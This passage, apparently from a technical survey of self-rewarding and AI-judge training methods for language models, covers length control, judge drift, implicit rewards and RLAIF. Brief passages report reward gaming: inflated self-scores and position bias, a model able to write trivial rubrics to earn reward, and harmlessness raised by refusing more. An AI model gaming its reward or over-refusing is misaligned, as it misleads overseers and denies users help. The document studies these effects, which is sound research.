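The researchers also changed how scores become pairs. They place answers with similar scores in bands, and a parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets the width of the bands. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the bands are

$$\text{top: } \bigl[(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\bigr],\qquad \text{bottom: } \bigl[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}\bigr].$$

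The shortest answer in the top band becomes the chosen one, and the longest answer in the bottom band becomes the rejected one. Suppose the judge gives six invented answers these average scores:

| Answer | Score | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.7 | 1,900 |
| C | 4.5 | 1,500 |
| D | 4.1 | 2,700 |
| E | 3.9 | 2,300 |
| F | 3.8 | 1,200 |

The scores span exactly one point. With $\rho=0.2$, the top band runs from 4.6 to 4.8 and contains A and B, and the bottom band runs from 3.8 to 4.0 and contains E and F. The rule pairs B, the shorter of the top two, with E, the longer of the bottom two. Other values of $\rho$ give different pairs:

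| $\rho$ | Chosen over rejected | Score gap | Chosen answer's extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A over F | 1.0 | +1,400 |
| 0.2 | B over E | 0.8 | −400 |
| 0.4 | C over D | 0.4 | −1,200 |

Setting $\rho$ to 0 restores the ordinary rule of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which in this example teaches the policy to write longer answers. Larger values teach it to write shorter ones, but they reduce the difference in score between the two answers. Above 0.5 the bands overlap, and the chosen answer could have a lower score than the rejected one. The researchers used 0 in the first round and limited length by dropping pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters. They then used 0.32 for two rounds and 0.4 for the last.

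They tested the rule in the last round of a comparison run, which used self-judging without the meta-judge.

| $\rho$ in the last round | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |

Moving from 0 to 0.3 lowered the policy's raw win rate by 4.2 points and raised its length-controlled (LC) win rate by 1.2 points. The LC gain is too small to be conclusive, so the safest reading is that the rule shortened the answers by an eighth without an obvious loss of quality. A researcher who looked only at raw scores would conclude that the rule did harm.

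### Did training the judge help?

The LC win rate rose from 22.9% for the seed model to 39.4% after four rounds. The comparison run, which also had length control but no judge training, reached 35.5%.

| LC win rate | After fine-tuning on grading | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the meta-judge | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |
| Without it | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |

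Answers stayed at around 2,000 characters in both runs, so this improvement is much easier to interpret than the one Yuan and colleagues reported. It is less clear how much the meta-judge contributed. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, yet the runs were just 0.6 points apart after the third. Most of the final gap appeared in the fourth round, when both runs trained only on pairs of answers.

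The runs also used different length rules. The comparison run kept $\rho$ at 0 for three rounds and then used 0.1. Using a larger value in the last round raised its score only to 35.8%, so the last-round setting alone does not explain the gap, but the earlier rounds differed too. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Training the judge probably helped, but these runs don't show by how much.

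### How the judge drifts

The meta-judge deteriorated quickly between the first round and the second. When two judgements gave different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. Its position bias also grew. The judgement shown first won 68% of comparisons, up from 44%. When both judgements gave the same score, the one shown first won 88% of the time, up from 48%.

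If the meta-judge slightly prefers generous judgements, DPO makes them more probable. Because the judge and the meta-judge share their weights, this training may also strengthen the preference in the next round. The researchers measured the effect on a fixed set of answers from the seed model. After two rounds of judge training, the average score for these same answers had inflated from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

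Score inflation makes it harder to distinguish good answers from better ones. The judge partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asks for whole points. But the researchers found further improvements hard to detect as the answers approached the maximum score. They also say that position bias in the meta-judge hindered progress in the third round.

The judge's agreement with human rankings did not improve steadily either. It was 62.8% for the seed model, 57.7% after the first round, 66.6% after the second and 63.0% after the fourth. In the comparison run, it fell from 63.0% after the first round to 61.5% after the fourth. Yuan and colleagues had hoped that a better policy would also be a better judge, but this did not happen with Llama 3 8B. The researchers suggest that the policy's answers had become too different from the human-written answers in the test.

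### When the two answers become alike

Useful preference pairs may run out even if the judge stays accurate. Training improves the policy's worst answers as well as its best, and repeated preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tracked this in Llama 3.1 8B over four rounds of self-rewarding, using GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected answers in each round. The gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size.

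The update that DPO makes for one pair shows why this matters:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

The first gradient in the brackets is the change in the weights that would make the chosen answer more probable, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. If the two answers are nearly the same, the gradients nearly cancel, and if they are identical, there is no update. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the gradients is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. Their proof idealises the relation between texts and representations as smooth and one-to-one.

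Their remedy takes the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model. In each round, the current policy and the seed model each write seven answers, and the current policy scores them all. The current policy's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces the chosen answer. The current policy then trains on the updated pairs.

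For example, suppose the current policy's answers to a prompt score between 3.9 and 4.6. Ordinary self-rewarding pairs the best answer with the worst, a gap of 0.7. If the pair instead combines the temporary model's best answer, scored 4.8, with the seed model's worst, scored 2.3, the gap grows to 2.5.

Two rounds of this method take four DPO runs, as many as four ordinary rounds. With GPT-4o as the test judge, the best length-controlled win rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Using the seed model's answers as the rejected ones, without the temporary model, gave 25.7%, so these older answers account for most of the gain. The advantage over ordinary self-rewarding was 12.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B, but close to zero for a 3B Llama.

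These results seem to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of rejected answers makes little difference. Self-judged pairs may be an exception, because the two answers can be so close in quality that any increase in the gap helps. The method also changes the judge's role, because when the seed model wrote most of the rejected answers, the policy learns whatever distinguishes its newer answers from its older ones, including traits unrelated to quality.

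### Grading mathematics step by step

Self-rewarding did little to improve mathematical performance in the original experiments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that a single score for a long solution is unreliable and too coarse. In their test, GPT-4o matched the human evaluation 32% of the time when it scored whole solutions and 88% of the time when it compared two candidates for the next step. Matching a score is harder because there are more scores than steps to choose from, but the gap is large.

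In one method, the policy judges its own steps while it writes a solution. It generates six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs and counts each candidate's wins. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best one. If all six are tied, the policy goes back a step.

Over three rounds, this raised a 72B model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.9% to 60.6%, while ordinary self-rewarding lowered it from 57.1% to 55.8%. But about four-fifths of the gain came from two small competition sets, on which the model solved eight more problems out of 70. A 7B model's gains were spread more evenly and included 3.8 points on the larger MATH benchmark.

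The 7B model's accuracy as a judge barely changed, from 92.8% on 500 test pairs before the first round to 92.2% after the last. Much of that skill came from other models, since Zhang and colleagues had used a trained reward model and OpenAI's o1 to prepare the judging examples.

### Self-judging with a stronger seed model

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are old models, and a stronger policy might need less help to judge its own answers. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B and no grading examples. The policy writes four answers and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. Each answer's reward depends on how often it wins. Only comparisons between answers of similar length count, and a win earns more if the winner is shorter.

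The judge also receives a reward for each judgement, which is +1 if the winner it chose ranks above the loser overall and −1 if the winner ranks below. This makes the judge more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.37% | 55.07% | 3,100 |
| Self-Rewarding | 51.29% | 53.69% | 3,074 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.73% | 55.93% | 3,081 |
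| SERL | 59.90% | 69.88% | 3,017 |

The two older methods barely changed the policy. The test was slightly unfair to them because Ou and colleagues left out the initial fine-tuning on grading examples, which had made a large difference with Llama 2. SERL's gain is well beyond the margin of error, and longer answers can't explain it. But SERL's answers average about 1,000 characters more than the baseline's, so the LC scores may depend on extrapolation.

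Removing the judge's reward lowered the LC win rate to 54.5%. Without swapping the answer order, it was 54.0%, and the judge came to favour the second answer. Meta-Rewarding's judge had drifted towards favouring the first. In both cases training amplified a position bias, so developers need to check for it in every round.

### Self-judging in production models

Some companies use self-judging in their main models, usually alongside other sources of judgement. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, learned mathematics and coding from answers that a program could check. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared its own answers in pairs. Kimi's announcement gives writing a research report as an example of a task that cannot be checked automatically.

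According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot first trained the judge on public and in-house preference data. The judge then ranked answers using written criteria (rubrics). Some describe Moonshot's values for the assistant, some are meant to stop the policy from gaming the reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of prompt. During training, Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from tasks that a program could check.

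This regularly gives the judge outside evidence, which the Meta-Rewarding judge lacked. It relies on the assumption that learning to recognise a correct proof or a working program also makes a model better at judging an essay. That is plausible for the essay's factual accuracy and careful reasoning, but less so for its style.

Anthropic has used a form of self-judging since 2023, when it began training its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a document, called a constitution, that describes the values it wants the model to have. When it published a new version in January 2026, it said Claude uses the document to produce many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers. These rankings can help train future versions of Claude. Anthropic didn't say how much of Claude's preference data comes from them, or how it checks them.

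In both companies' systems, people wrote at least some of the standards. A model that writes its own standards may set easy ones. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes a training method in which the model writes a rubric before it answers and earns a reward for following it. The model could earn this reward by writing a few trivial criteria, which the paper gives as the reason for a separate format reward. The total reward also depends on how well the answer meets a reference rubric that the model did not write.

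## The model's own probabilities as the judgement

When a model judges its own answers by writing out scores, the scores depend on the wording of its instructions, and two answers often get the same score. Developers can instead derive a ranking of the answers from the model's probabilities, without prompting it to judge them. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and computing it for a finished answer takes one pass through the model. Ties almost never occur because the probabilities are precise numbers.

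### Deriving the implicit reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback seeks a policy that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for distance. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Combining the two terms gives

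$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. It does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that makes the KL term zero, namely $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

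$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. What remains is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to derive the DPO loss. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to obtain a reward model from a model already trained with DPO. This reward model can score answers that were not in the training data.

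Suppose a policy and its reference give these invented log-probabilities to two of the answers about boiling an egg:

| Answer | Policy | Reference | Difference | Implicit reward ($\beta=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 words) | −20 | −23 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B (29 words) | −52 | −60 | 8 | 0.8 |

Both models assign A a far higher probability, mainly because it is shorter and every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. The implicit reward is still higher for B, because DPO raised B's probability by a larger factor. Since $\sigma(0.8-0.3)$ is 0.62, the model predicts that whoever labelled its earlier training pairs would choose B 62% of the time.

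### Relabelling new answers

Chen and colleagues call their method DICE. They started with two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. In each round, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards formed the preference pair. The reference model was the policy from one round earlier.

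The implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although the lengths in UltraFeedback were almost balanced. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for each character, set to bring the average length difference close to zero. They also mixed in pairs from UltraFeedback so that the policy did not learn only from its own labels.

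| LC win rate | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.69% | 18.20% |
| Two more rounds on the old pairs | 4.96% | 21.04% |
| Two rounds of prompted self-judging | 14.14% | 21.80% |
| Two rounds of DICE | 20.71% | 27.55% |

DICE's advantage is well beyond the margin of error, but the implicit reward alone does not explain it. Without the length penalty and the old pairs, Zephyr reached 13.3% after one round, compared with 15.4% with prompted self-judging. Adding the penalty raised the score to 18.9%, but doubling it lowered the score to 14.4%, as the answers shrank to 876 characters.

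A test on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers gives better evidence for the judge itself. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data. A reward model trained on 555,000 pairs reached 65.6%, too close to show that the implicit reward is clearly better. Some of the implicit reward's agreement with GPT-4o may come from the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback, which DICE still relies on even though it needs no new labels. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

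*IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method. It asks the model whether an answer is suitable and takes the probability that the model's first word is "Yes" as the score. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, Mistral-7B-Instruct ranked 78% of pairs correctly this way and 17% when it wrote scores from 1 to 5. Guessing would give 50%, so the 17% mostly reflects ties. The wording of the prompt still matters. Using instructions meant for other kinds of question lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 78% to 58%.

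### Comparing the current round with the last

An implicit reward always ranks one answer above another, even when the two are equally good. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the previous round's model as a check. The policy writes five answers, and the current and previous models each rank them by implicit reward. In the first round, the previous model is the reference itself, so it ranks by plain probability.

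Five answers make ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight of them, the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. (Wang and colleagues calculate it from Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, as $C=(\tau+1)/2$.) They average $C$ over all prompts and use it to soften the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w\succ y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l\succ y_w)$$

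Training on an ordinary label always pushes the policy's implicit rewards for the two answers further apart, but with $C=0.8$ it stops when those rewards give the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning. Because $C$ is an average for the whole round, it softens every label equally, including those on which the two rankings agree.

The main tests use five benchmarks with known answers. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain science questions, SIQA asks about everyday social situations, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. Most of the training prompts are questions from the training sets of these benchmarks, without the answers.

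Wang and colleagues also trained an "Oracle" variant, in which an outside reward model, InternLM2, scored the answers. They improved its scores with the correct answers to the training questions, which an ordinary reward model would not have. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks.

| Seed model | Source of labels | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Implicit reward alone | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
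| Llama 2 | CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama 2 | Oracle | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
| Llama 3 | Implicit reward alone | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama 3 | CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| Llama 3 | Oracle | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

For Llama 2, CREAM prevented a collapse but raised the fine-tuned model's score by only about one point, while the Oracle raised it by ten. For Llama 3, CREAM finished ahead of the Oracle. Nearly all of its lead came from GSM8K, where the Oracle policy's score fell from 80.8% to 76.0% in the second round. These results are weak evidence that a model's own probabilities can replace an outside judge, but they suggest that a stronger seed model relies less on one.

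The benefit of softening is clearer over more rounds. After five rounds, Llama 3 had fallen to 68.6% with the implicit reward alone. With CREAM it was at 82.7%, down from a peak of 83.7% after three rounds.

Measuring the rate may matter less than softening the labels. With a fixed rate chosen by hand, Llama 2 reached 49.95% after two rounds, almost as high as with the measured rate, although Llama 3 reached only 81.29%. For the first round, an appendix lists an average rate of 0.39, but the main text gives 0.73 for the same pair of models. If training used the lower figure, the loss gave more weight to the reversed labels than to the original ones.

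The two models' rankings became much more consistent under CREAM, but consistent rankings can still be wrong. A model that barely changed between rounds would produce almost the same rankings each time, including the mistaken ones. Wang and colleagues report that ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70%.

### Making two internal judgements agree

A model trained with DPO can judge a pair of answers by its implicit reward or by answering a prompt. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in Mistral-7B over three rounds of prompted self-judging. The methods disagreed on 50 to 52% of new pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

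If the judges' errors are independent, two judges that are each right 70% of the time would disagree on 42% of pairs, and disagreement would reach 50% only if at least one of them were no better than chance. The prompted judge is more likely to be the one at chance, since its accuracy on RewardBench was only about 50%.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, SCIR, adds a term to the loss that pulls the two judgements together. When one judgement is more than 70% confident, training moves the other towards it. Training also rewards confident predictions, which prevents the judgements from agreeing by both being 50%. The prompted judgement is averaged over two sets of instructions and both answer orders. DPO then uses only the pairs on which both judgements choose the same answer. Because the model labels the pairs during training, the labels change as the model changes.

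| LC win rate, Mistral-7B | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-judging | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| Skywork, an outside reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |

SCIR gained far more than the alternatives, though its answers also doubled in length, to 1,941 characters. Only part of the gain came from the agreement term. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round without it, the policy still reached 22.7%, and it reached 22.4% without selecting and relabelling pairs during training.

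On RewardBench, labels were more accurate when the two judgements agreed than when either was used alone. Agreement is therefore a useful filter, but both judgements come from the same weights. If both favour a response because of the same flaw, the filter keeps the pair and the loss makes the model more confident in that preference.

### When judging is easier than writing

DICE spreads the preferences in old labels to new answers. It is less obvious how a model could improve without any labels, since it cannot create information that it does not already have. The usual explanation is that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

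$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\bigl(f[w(\hat u_g)]\bigr)-J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average quality of model $f$'s answers. The judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g$, and the function $w$ turns the scores into weights, for example by keeping only answers above a threshold. The gap is how much this weighting raises the average quality. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct, and the model approves 50 answers, of which 30 are correct. Accuracy is 40% among all the answers and 60% among the approved ones, a gap of 20 points. The relative gap divides this by the 60 points of possible improvement, which gives a third. This measures what the judge contributes before any training, so it excludes training gains unrelated to judgement, such as learning to put the answer in the required format.

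Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from several families of models that had not been aligned. On maths problems, the smallest models had almost no gap. With some judging methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. Writing reasons before a score was more reliable than using the probability of the word "Correct". This seems to contradict Garg and colleagues, but they compared pairs of answers, where tied scores do more damage than in filtering a large sample.

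A model may gain nothing from filtering its answers with its own checks, even on a task that is easy to check in principle. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from their own checks. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17.0 points from filtering, while the 7B version gained nothing. On trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than one point, since a model that has not learned a fact usually cannot verify it either.

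Newer experiments qualify the result for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training, but training on unrelated facts reopened it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. These experiments compared answering a yes-or-no question with producing the fact, so they do not directly measure how much a model would gain by filtering its own answers.

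Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but confirmed both the old and new answers as correct. A model like this could approve an outdated answer when judging its own output.

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of filtering and training, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. The chance that at least one of many sampled answers was correct also fell. They suggest that the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

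### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-improvement as "sharpening", which means moving probability towards the answers the model already rates highest. The simplest version uses the log-probability of the whole answer as the reward. Unlike the implicit reward, this reward uses no reference model and needs no earlier preference labels.

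This can help because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its most probable first token may not begin its most probable answer. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.6 but leads to three answers, each with a probability of 0.2 overall. Another opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one answer. Always choosing the most likely next token misses that answer, even though it is the most probable. Scoring a written answer is easy, even when finding the most probable one would take an enormous search.

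Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Correct answers to maths problems also tended to be more probable than wrong ones. Training on the selected answers made some of the improvement permanent. The theory for this kind of training requires coverage, meaning the starting model must already give good answers enough probability for them to appear in the samples.

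Putting the log-probability into the formula for $\pi^*$ shows what sharpening does:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each update squares the starting model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model has three possible answers for how long to boil the egg, and the second is correct:

| Answer | Start | After one update | After two |
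|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven minutes | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Six and a half minutes | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Four minutes | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Sharpening would have helped if the correct answer had started in first place. Instead, the model becomes more certain of its mistake.

### A guarantee for repeated rounds

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to repeated rounds. The reward is again the log-probability of the answer, now under the current policy. Training fits the size of the difference in reward between two answers, which ordinary DPO discards. The proof makes three assumptions:

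- The model can represent the exact solution to each update.
- In every round and for every prompt, the most probable answer has a probability of at least $c$, which is above zero.
- The log-probability of that answer exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$, which is also above zero.

The quality of the starting model enters through $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's top answer. If the top answer always has a probability of 0.5, $\kappa_0$ is 2. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, let $y_T^*$ be the final policy's most probable answer. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

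$$P_x\bigl[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\bigr]\;\lesssim\;\frac{a+b_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad a=c^{-1/2},\qquad b_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final policy still has low confidence in its top answer, where $\delta$ sets how much uncertainty is acceptable. More pairs lower the bound. The influence of the starting model, $b_T$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single update can fail if the starting model's confidence is low enough, and conclude that repeated updates overcome a poor start.

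Their definitions make the result weaker than it sounds. The constant $c$ is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$ and $b_T$ cannot exceed $a$. Even unlimited rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. Long answers also make $a$ very large. If no token in a 100-token answer has a probability above 0.9, the whole answer has a probability below 0.00003, and $a$ is at least 194. With a few thousand pairs per round, the bound then exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative, unless the omitted constants are very small.

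The theorem does not cover prompted judges, so it cannot explain the gains that Yuan and colleagues reported or rule out the drift seen in Meta-Rewarding. It does not cover DICE or CREAM either, because they compare the policy with a reference model and train on chosen and rejected labels.

The bound measures only how confident the policy is in its own top answer, so the guarantee also doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct or whether people would prefer it. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. If the model in the egg example became 99% certain of eleven minutes, that would count as a success.

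## A stronger outside model as the judge

Developers can have a more capable model label the policy's answers. This model may correctly prefer an answer saying that eleven minutes of boiling gives a hard yolk, even when the policy assigns high probability to the opposite. Its labels contain information that the policy's own probabilities lack, but they also reflect its biases and errors.

### From written principles to GPT-4's scores

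Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles, then trained on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model compared pairs of answers under similar principles, and its choices became the labels for harmlessness. The labels for helpfulness still came from people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) note in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Anthropic did not test how well the model's labels worked compared with human ones.

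The UltraFeedback dataset, released in October 2023, used a much stronger judge, GPT-4. Its developers collected four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of models, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Hugging Face used the scores to train Zephyr-7B with DPO, taking the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

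Before DPO, Zephyr had learned to imitate conversations written by GPT-3.5, a weaker model than its judge. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) argues that this mismatch accounts for nearly all the improvement from AI feedback in pipelines of this kind. In its experiments, a model that only imitated GPT-4's answers did better than one that imitated GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's judgements. A large improvement after labelling by a strong judge may therefore mean only that the earlier training used a weak teacher. The size of the improvement also varied considerably with the base model, the judge and the test.

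### Model labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared training on a model's labels with training on human labels, a comparison that Constitutional AI had left out. They call the first method RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The policy was Google's PaLM 2 Extra Small, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 Large. After the judge wrote out its reasoning about two answers, the researchers recorded its probabilities for the replies "1" and "2" and averaged them over both answer orders. They trained a reward model on these probabilities and used it to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. They trained a second policy the same way with human labels, and people evaluated the results.

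| Human evaluation | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the fine-tuned baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on model labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because a policy can raise that rate by refusing more often. Lee and colleagues estimate that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

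The judge agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs. People agreed with each other on 73 to 77% of pairs in the same dataset, but this comparison favors the judge, which was tested only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident. On helpfulness, agreement reached 69.1% with the best prompt. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions for judging summaries lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

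### Labelling answers as the policy writes them

The reward model in those experiments learned from answers written before the policy began to change. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the judge instead labels new answers throughout training. At each step of this method, called OAIF, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, the judge picks one, and DPO or a similar loss updates the policy. The models were again PaLM 2 Extra Small and PaLM 2 Large.

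On Reddit summaries, ordinary DPO with a fixed set of human-labelled pairs improved quickly, then deteriorated after about 3,500 steps. The online version kept improving. Human raters compared the best model of each kind:

| Task | Online DPO wins | Tie | Ordinary DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

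The margins are large, but the two versions differ in both the answers and the labels. Ordinary DPO used human labels on other models' answers, so the result does not show that PaLM 2 judged better than people. The margins more likely come from using fresh answers.

OAIF also makes it easy to change the standard for judging answers. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter answers, the policy's average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its answers were still better than the fine-tuned baseline's. With a reward model, the same change would have required new labels and retraining.

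### How much the judge's size matters

Lee and colleagues varied the size of the judge. When judging summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with people 78.0% of the time, the Small version 73.8% and the Extra Small version 62.7%. Smaller models also showed more position bias, which may explain part of the lower agreement.

The effect on the trained policy was much smaller, at least on this task. The Extra Small judge was the same size as the policy and was right far less often than the Large judge. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on its labels to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the Large judge's labels. The difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

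How developers use the judge may matter as much as its size. When the Extra Small judge scored answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model, the win rate against the baseline rose to 74%. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that the leading models, though more capable, do not necessarily give much better feedback.

Parameter counts are also a poor way to compare judges from different generations. Apertus 1.5's developers found that a 2026 judge with 27 billion parameters can outperform a 2025 judge with 235 billion.

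### One token per score

Many later pipelines kept UltraFeedback's four aspects. For Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, GPT-4o scored four answers per prompt from 1 to 5 on each aspect. Some answers came from Tülu's own fine-tuned model and the rest from other models. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer, and a lower-scoring one the rejected answer. Other researchers later matched the result without GPT-4o.

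Apertus 1.5, a Swiss family of open models from October 2026, shows how developers now do this on a larger scale. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the pipeline in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. The judge, Qwen3-235B from the Chinese company Alibaba, sees one answer and the instructions for one aspect. It writes no reasoning and can produce only one token, a digit from 1 to 5. The researchers take its probabilities for the five digits, rescale them to add up to one, and calculate the expected value:

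$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the digit $k$. The example below uses invented probabilities for the helpfulness of two answers.

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
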